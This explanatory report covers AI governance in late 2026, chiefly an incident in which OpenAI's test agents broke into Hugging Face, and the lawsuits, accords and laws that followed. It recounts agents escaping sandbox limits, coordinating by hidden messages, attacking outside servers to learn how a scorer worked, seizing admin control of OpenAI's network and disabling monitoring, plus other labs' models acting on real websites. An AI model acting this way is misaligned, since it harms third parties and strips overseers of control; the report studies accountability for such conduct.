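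The leaders were very close in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index on 9 November, and eight days later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Results on other tests were less even. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and Astra 70.3% with the standard set-up, but Astra scored 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. A company can also have an internal lead that public scores don't reflect. The cryptography findings suggest that the companies' internal models were fairly close as well, because two companies made the findings separately with unreleased models and Google was making some progress too. However, the gap can't be measured without the discovery dates, which are missing.

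The evidence on whether AI speeds up research is mixed, even within Google DeepMind. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. On 29 November, The News International reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI is doing more of the work while advances are getting harder to find. The difference could also come from different ways of measuring progress, or from a real change within a few weeks.

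Other evidence points towards acceleration. METR, a non-profit evaluator, calculated from OpenAI's figures that the company's models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, made them four times as productive on average. But faster staff do not necessarily make the whole company four times faster. Suppose that half the time in a research project goes on people's work and half on experiments that run on chips. If the people work four times faster, the project takes:

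0.5 ÷ 4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the original time

The project would then finish only 1.6 times as fast. AI would have to get by with fewer experiments, or design much better ones, to produce the acceleration Cotra has in mind. In an Epoch AI test published in October, two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, so models still had some trouble with original research.

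Experiments also need chips and electricity, and a government can delay both, which gives states some protection. But this protection works slowly, because a company that pulled ahead through better algorithms could keep using the chips it already had and might not need more until it was too late to stop it. Producing weapons would be harder for the company, because it would need factories and materials that officials might notice.

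The US government can also still change suppliers, as the Pentagon did with Claude, because several developers have models of similar quality. If one company were as far ahead as Cotra fears, the government would have no comparable replacement, and refusing to buy from it would mainly hurt the government. The late 2026 evidence therefore does not show that any company is close to overpowering the United States. A small country that has no frontier developer and cannot compel one already faces this imbalance to some degree.

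Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought the government was more likely to take over the companies, partly or completely. The NSA's reported influence over unreleased models makes this objection more plausible, since officials seem to have intervened long before any company became a military threat. But Linch acknowledged that government control of the best AI would bring its own dangers of concentrated power.

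Cotra would rather prevent the lead from becoming a private advantage. One way would be to keep several companies at the same level, but this is hard to arrange, and a close race leaves each of them less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. The cryptography findings show why this is difficult, since a model that can find weaknesses in the internet's encryption would be available to criminals and hostile states as well as to governments and competitors. Safeguards might help, but then customers would not get quite the same model as the company's own staff. Giving only approved organisations access to the full model would be safer, though the company would decide which ones to approve unless a public body took over that decision.

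Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing this. Such a model would have to refuse an illegal order from its own developer. Someone would also have to decide which country's law it follows when laws conflict. Both proposals need an outside body that can verify what happens inside the company, including how it trains models that nobody else has seen.

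## OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and who made it answer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI took more than a week to trace the attack to them. OpenAI accepts that its agents were responsible, so the incident is a fairly clear test of who can make a frontier developer explain itself.

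### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the models' full abilities. It had given the agents no direct internet access and meant them to work separately, but they got around both limits through a shared service for installing software.

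METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task and took part anyway, though a few refused.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit did not allow the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents soon worked out their flags by a forbidden route, but they expected an automatic scorer to reject flags they had not earned properly. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging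 Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and collected passwords and access keys. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). After losing access to Hugging Face on 13 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's own research network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of part of it.

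### How people found out

In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the warning did not get to the people who later needed it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and let the tests resume. OpenAI now admits that it should have responded earlier, and says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI tested this after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

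Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says it first learned of the problem from a security alert on 19 July. It connected the alert to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day. According to California's attorney general, however, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. A court should be able to determine which version is right if it gets to see OpenAI's logs and emails.

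In September, Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI's agents had also used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, as well as census data. OpenAI found that they had read only public information there. But Transluce, an independent research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on a Department of Education website and failed. It saw similar activity on other federal and state websites, though it could not attribute all of it to OpenAI. Transluce had found some of this on the open web and told OpenAI about it.

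Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI said on 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations of cases in which its models had bypassed someone's security controls, slowed down an online service or otherwise harmed a website. Many of these organisations presumably didn't know about the incidents until OpenAI notified them.

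### Who could ask questions

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, began their investigation by agreement with OpenAI. Three researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at its offices over three visits, and the investigators say the later visits greatly improved their report. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

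OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour, and none asked whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. This unusually candid admission shows that investigators who depend on developers' invitations are in a weak position.

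Duball also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed having been the company's contact for METR and Redwood during the review. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. A company needs to protect its secrets, but the firings may make employees at other developers more careful about what they tell evaluators.

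A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted the law to require investigations after serious incidents, like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence without the airline's consent. The NTSB cannot fine anyone, and lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it easier for witnesses to be frank. An equivalent for AI would have to work quickly. METR thinks fully investigating an incident's causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

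Two public bodies have been able to demand answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on the 30th. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The FTC is examining whether AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceived them.

A subpoena does not guarantee a useful reply. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of sending public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. But OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27 such incidents. The two numbers may be based on different definitions, and some of the incidents were probably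 minor. Still, the public would not have known about the larger number without an official who could insist on an answer.

### Judgement and consequences

OpenAI itself was the first to judge its conduct, writing that the incident "should never have occurred" and calling it a "warning shot". It then paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the models it was preparing for release, and shut down and encrypted the experimental model that had led the attack. These steps were a real setback for OpenAI, whose largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. But no outside body had ordered the pause or could decide when it should end. Securing the model this way was sensible, but it also kept METR from testing it.

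| Response | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause and shelved model | None, a company decision | Some training resumed in August, and new models have since come out |
| METR and Redwood's investigation | Agreement with OpenAI | Report published on 26 August |
| FTC investigation | FTC Act, against unfair or deceptive practices | Subpoenas sent in October, no known penalty |
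| Florida's request for an emergency order | The state's existing lawsuit over ChatGPT | Filed on 28 September, no known order |
| California's lawsuit | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law | Filed on 16 November |

No federal agency appears to have imposed a sanction. The FTC may yet do so, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It more often obtains an order that sets conditions, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Criminal law also fits the incident poorly, because the main federal hacking statute applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and no one at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack. The White House and the leading developers later reached a voluntary accord in September, but it carries no penalties.

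The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, could also examine such incidents. Its 40 experts provide governments with assessments of research on AI's risks and benefits. They can help governments agree on what happened and how likely it is to happen again, but they cannot summon or punish a company.

### Florida and California

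Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was already suing OpenAI and Altman over harm ChatGPT had allegedly done to users, including children. On 28 September he asked a state court in Highlands County for an emergency order, WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports. The order would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

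Uthmeier's request would change OpenAI's conduct more than any other response to the incident, but it is probably the hardest to win. Courts grant emergency orders sparingly, and a county judge may hesitate to control research that a company does in California. The request also combines two different complaints, and evidence about escaped test agents does little to prove that ChatGPT harms teenagers. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) describes the request's claim that OpenAI's systems had "infiltrated" government websites, which overstates what OpenAI found at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of the request, so the filing has not stopped its work.

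California's case focuses on how OpenAI tests its models. Bonta argues that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while knowing its safeguards were too weak. He also calls the testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares, as when a factory poisons a river. He argues that anyone with a computer on the internet now has to bear the risk and cost of OpenAI's experiments.

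The deception claim looks easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's public promises with its internal records. But it may also discourage openness. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. If a company's disclosures become evidence against it, its lawyers will advise it to disclose and promise less. Laws that require companies to report incidents reduce this problem, because staying silent is then risky too.

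### OpenAI's reply and the other companies

OpenAI said the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the published reports, the stronger safeguards and a new procedure for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. OpenAI also says the July events did not affect its customers' data.

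Other developers had similar incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to hide what they did. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

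OpenAI is therefore right that the problem is common, and a rule that covered only OpenAI would make little sense. The argument is weaker as a defence in court, because drivers who speed cannot usually escape a fine by pointing at other cars, and a company should have prepared for a well-known danger. The Hugging Face attack also involved far more agents than a single test gone wrong, and Altman himself called it the most severe event the company had seen. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Bonta has said he is watching Anthropic closely too.

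### What a lawsuit can do

A lawsuit gives California most of the powers METR lacked. If the case proceeds past OpenAI's early objections, the state can request internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. The state can ask whether the safeguards were adequate, whether managers ignored warnings in May, and what happened in the 80 or more incidents. In Bovens's terms, the court can question OpenAI, judge it and impose consequences.

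The consequences could be tiny or very large. The law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and California has sued both OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its business. Suppose the judge counted one violation for every loss of control, or instead one for every Californian who relied on a false promise, and that there were a million of them:

- 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000
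- 1,000,000 × $2,500 × 2 = $5 billion

The lower figure roughly equals the value of the free model access that METR's team used in six days. The higher one would matter even to OpenAI, but the state would have to prove far more to get it. California has won large sums by counting individual acts of deception. In a case about pelvic implants, Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million after the courts counted misleading brochures and other marketing. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests models might matter more than the money, because it would affect the next test.

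These cases are slow. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the company's last appeal failed in 2023. In another public nuisance case, local governments in California sued lead paint makers in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. By the time Bonta sued OpenAI, four months after the attack, the company had released its next generation of models. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but would have to do so before hearing all the evidence.

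Someone also has to bring the case. Hugging Face is the most obvious victim, but its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its cooperation, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defence. A small firm may have good reason to prefer such help to a long lawsuit. Private individuals can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, and most people the agents put at risk could not prove such a loss. A state attorney general can sue without proving one, but that leaves the decision to an elected official who may have other priorities, and a company's home state may worry about losing jobs and tax revenue.

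Most civil cases in the United States end in a settlement. A settlement could bring safer testing within months, and California could insist on an independent monitor with regular access to OpenAI's records. But companies often settle partly to keep their documents out of court. Unless the state makes publication a condition of the settlement, the public might get better safeguards without learning what happened in most of the 80 incidents.

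## The White House accord and the laws that bind companies

California's lawsuit may eventually make OpenAI answer for its testing, but it covers only one company and came after the damage. General rules could require every developer to take precautions and report its failures. The White House left such rules to the companies on 29 September 2026.

That day President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out much of the compute for frontier AI, are not on the list.

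### What the companies promised

The accord takes up two pages, one of them for signatures, and sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
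4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

No public body chooses the auditor, so each company presumably hires its own. If the auditor found that the monitoring had failed, it would tell the board committee, which could order repairs or accept the managers' assurance that the fault was minor. The accord creates no legal duty to tell anyone else and has no penalty or enforcer.

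Financial audits are partly similar, since a listed company's board committee also hires the outside auditor. But American law adds a public body that inspects the auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company for false accounts. The AI accord has neither of these public checks. In Bovens's terms, the forum is the company's own board, which does not act for the public.

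Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A reasonable argument for this approach is that the companies employ most of the people who understand these models and can change a voluntary standard within weeks, whereas a statute can take years. Six competitors also endorsed outside audits through the accord, which leaves room for legislation later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks as saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

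Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, thinks companies have had long enough to show that self-regulation works (*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, 2026). She points out that they made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and that carmakers, banks and drug companies all have to follow binding safety rules. She also compares the roughly $10 million annual budget of the government's AI testing centre with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because there are thousands of drugs and only a few frontier developers, but $10 million is very little for testing the models of companies this rich.

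Another criticism is that the accord gives officials too much discretion. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that in September Trump had warned AI companies not to slow development and threatened to use "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against any that did. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, attended the signing and revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Within days, Trump appointed him to a task force that manages relations with those companies. The accord may therefore be less voluntary than it looks, but the pressure behind it depends on what the administration wants at the time. Austin also notes that neither Congress nor the public had a vote on the accord.

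### The bill that failed on the same day

A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would have required developers to give the government access to their models 45 days before release. It also would have set deadlines for reporting incidents. Opponents blocked it on the day of the signing.

The bill would have given a public body information that goes to company boards under the accord, and a developer that missed a deadline would have broken the law. The 45 days would give officials some time to find a problem, warn the company or go to court, although access does not by itself let the government stop a release.

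The main objection is delay. With the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rising by about 14 points a year, a 45-day wait would cost:

14 × 45 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.7 points

That is a small loss at the recent pace, and it is smaller still if the government tests a model while the company finishes its own checks. If progress were ten times faster, the same wait would mean a loss of 17 points. Developers would then have more reason to object, but officials would also have more reason to want the time.

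### "Not optional"

The administration soon sounded stricter. In early October Anthropic told the government that a model in testing had filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's real website. The model should have used a practice copy of the form, but the copy had failed to load. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

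The Super Intelligence Force, a new task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, responded on 9 October that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents and repair any harm. It added that "this notification and remediation process is not optional," in a statement that Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) print in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

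The statement names no statute or penalty. It relies on the government's responsibility for national security and on a memorandum of understanding with the frontier developers. Such a memorandum usually records what the parties intend to do, without creating duties that a court will enforce. Three weeks earlier, Merken and Scarcella (2026) had asked in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* and found no federal law that generally required it. Some older laws apply to particular kinds of harm:

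- A company listed on the stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.
- All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data.
- The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety.

A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the behaviour leaked no data and harmed no investor or consumer. Anthropic's visa applications were probably such a case.

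An earlier federal reporting duty had a firmer legal basis. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He could issue a new one under the same act, though companies might challenge it in court.

His agencies instead published advice. A week after the "not optional" statement, NIST, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). All ten of its practices are voluntary, including the ninth, "Notify Government".

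Their document is useful because it defines what companies should report. In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. A near miss, which creates a foreseeable risk of such an incident, is also worth reporting. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that ordinary hacking targets a computer system, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. A criminal tricking a model into sending spam is misuse, but a model filing a real visa application when it is supposed to be practising looks like a control incident.

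Frank reports can become evidence against the companies that write them, and the task force apparently came to see this as a problem. In mid-November it advised federal agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The article, from the software company Emergent, is unreliable on some details, so the exact terms are uncertain. If the article is right, the administration went from ordering companies to report to offering them some protection from liability in return within about five weeks.

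Companies may well report incidents anyway, because the government is a large customer and can open investigations, and the Pentagon had already shown how it could treat a supplier that displeased it. That gives the task force some control over them, but a company that kept an incident secret would not clearly have broken any federal law.

### California, New York and the European Union

Binding rules for frontier developers come mainly from two American states and the European Union. California's SB 53 became law exactly one year before the White House accord. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

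| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must disclose | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | A public summary of training data; technical documents and, for the largest models, serious incidents to regulators |
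| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | In force since January 2026; no known fine | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026; no known fine |
| Smaller firms | Fewer duties and no fines below $500 million in revenue | Largely exempt | Simpler ways to comply, and some exemptions for open models |

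California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it will manage catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer does not follow it. If a signatory copied the accord's four layers into its framework, California could therefore enforce a promise that the White House cannot. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project tested this part of the law by alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI denied this, and no public penalty followed.

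The law requires companies to report only a narrow set of incidents. They must report stolen model weights or a loss of control if someone is killed or injured, and harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape supervision, but only if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only under the deception rule, and lawyers could dispute whether that rule applies. The visa applications almost certainly would not count. Both incidents fit the federal definition, which companies follow voluntarily.

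State laws also require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. The recommended federal practices do include preserving evidence, keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter and finding the root cause. OpenAI's staff erased the agents' messages when they rebuilt a crashed service, so a binding rule on evidence could have made a real difference to that investigation. A state could fill much of the gap by copying the federal advice into its law.

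The penalties differ enormously. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximums are:

- California: $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of revenue
- European Union: 3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 million fine would not by itself deter a frontier developer. However, California could find many violations, and companies also want to avoid bad publicity.

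The European Commission also has stronger powers. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025. Those that sign it agree to make a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds all five companies.

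In Bovens's terms, the Commission comes closest to a complete forum because it can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. But it has been able to fine these companies only since August 2026 and has not yet done so. The act applies to models that companies offer in Europe, so it is unclear how far it covers an experimental model that a developer tests in California and never sells.

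### Thresholds and smaller firms

All three laws are designed to spare small companies. Switzerland's Apertus falls below both the European and Californian thresholds for large models, while OpenAI's GPT-4 would exceed only the European one.

However, a threshold based on training can miss important models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the first models trained to reason step by step would have fallen below many such thresholds, although they were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold also covers more small developers as computing gets cheaper. Ball would regulate the company, including everything it builds for internal use, instead of the model. California's revenue test partly takes this approach.

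Voluntary rules can be harder on small firms than these laws. In August 2026 the leading AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed on a voluntary framework, which the government did not publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. A start-up can read SB 53 and find out that it is exempt, but it cannot prepare for rules it has not seen.

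### Whether Congress will override the states

Federal pre-emption means that a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. Companies like the idea because it would let them follow one set of rules instead of fifty. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so pre-emption still depends on Congress or the courts.

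The White House (2026) has since proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, in which it asks Congress to override state laws it considers too burdensome. Congress had not enacted the framework by the end of November, and the state laws still stood. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a Great American AI Act in June.

OpenAI published its own plan in the same week. Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the plan calls for "reverse federalism", in which a federal law would adopt rules that states have already passed or are considering. This could help people in the 48 states without a law like California's or New York's. But if states could no longer add stricter rules, one weak federal law would replace the only binding American rules for frontier AI, and Congress might take years to strengthen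 it.

A bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones. The system Kornbluh describes is quite different from the accord's. The government would assign testers to check a model before its release or before wide use inside the company. Developers would have to report incidents and pay for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. A company could not choose a lenient auditor, but the government would need to find enough competent ones.

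### What company leaders have asked for

Amodei went much further than the accord in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts evaluators inside the companies and lets the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give people time to examine the stronger model first.

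On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only once they can show adequate safeguards. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often because those companies helped write them. Sacks has a point about fixed costs. Anthropic can easily afford permanent evaluators and a large legal department, but a new competitor might not be able to, and customers would then have fewer developers to choose from.

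The charge fits the proposed wait less well, because the wait would slow whichever company had the strongest model and give the others time to catch up. Anthropic would lose by it whenever it was ahead. Lawmakers could also solve much of the cost problem by exempting companies below a certain revenue, as California does. Amodei's motives matter less than the details of the law, which Congress would write. A more serious difficulty is that developers outside the United States would not have to wait unless their own governments agreed to a similar rule.

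### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree to slow down together could violate American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more for less. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

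The subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed. Several executives can support the same policy in public without making a deal, and the law gives companies wide freedom to ask the government for rules, even rules that would limit competition. The companies also released models in the following weeks, which makes it harder to argue that they had slowed down. The suit may still discourage them from discussing specific delays with one another.

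The White House accord seems to address this by endorsing regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards. Austin compares the endorsement to "a soft antitrust waiver", and warns that the administration could still threaten to enforce the law against cooperation it dislikes. The accord also offers little protection from the subscribers, since private parties can sue under antitrust law without the government's approval. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

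A law like Warner's or Amodei's would mostly avoid the problem. If Congress told every developer to wait, no company would have to agree on anything with its competitors.

### Private overseers with a public licence

Some proposals would have private experts oversee the companies under a government licence. Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump administration on AI, set out a version of this in 2025. It would work in four steps:

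1. The government authorises several private bodies to oversee frontier developers.
2. A developer chooses whether to join one of them.
3. The private body checks that the developer meets a higher standard of care and certifies it.
4. In return, the developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, while several private bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and quality. These bodies could also pass safety information between developers, which reduces the antitrust risk.

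Competition could lower standards instead, because a developer might choose the least demanding body. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around in this way for favourable credit ratings. Ball anticipates this problem and includes safeguards, such as government oversight of the private bodies. But officials would need enough expertise to notice when a body had become too lenient, and Ball proposes private oversight partly because governments have trouble keeping up.

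The reward also has a drawback for other people, because someone injured by a customer using a model might lose the right to sue the developer. The protection covers only misuse by customers, so it would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, which involved no customer. Developers seeking protection from liability for their own agents would have less reason to join, and those agents caused most of the incidents in 2026.

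California is considering a compulsory version. According to Kornbluh, a plan from an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned would have state-licensed auditors monitor the largest developers continuously. Those developers would have to prove that they can shut a model down, and the state could order a shutdown. This plan depends less on what a company finds worthwhile, and the state could act on the auditors' findings.

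OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reports. They have modelled it on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, which can fine its members or expel them from the business. But the SEC supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Austin notes that the AI companies' body has no such supervisor, so its founders, who also pay for it, could weaken a rule they found inconvenient.

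### What the public wants

Polls show broad support for stronger rules, although the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Poll | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, 2026 | Immediate federal regulation of AI | 57% |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 2026 | A pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | Independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% |

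Austin cites all three results. Wording probably explains much of the gap between 57% and 86%. Most people like the sound of independent safety standards, while "federal regulation" puts off some who distrust the government. The pause question also combines two things, so someone who mainly objects to a nearby data centre could support a pause without a strong view on AI research.

The Quinnipiac question mentions a drawback, which makes its result more informative than the answer to a simple question about safety. A 2025 Gallup survey went further by having respondents choose between safety and speed, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules.

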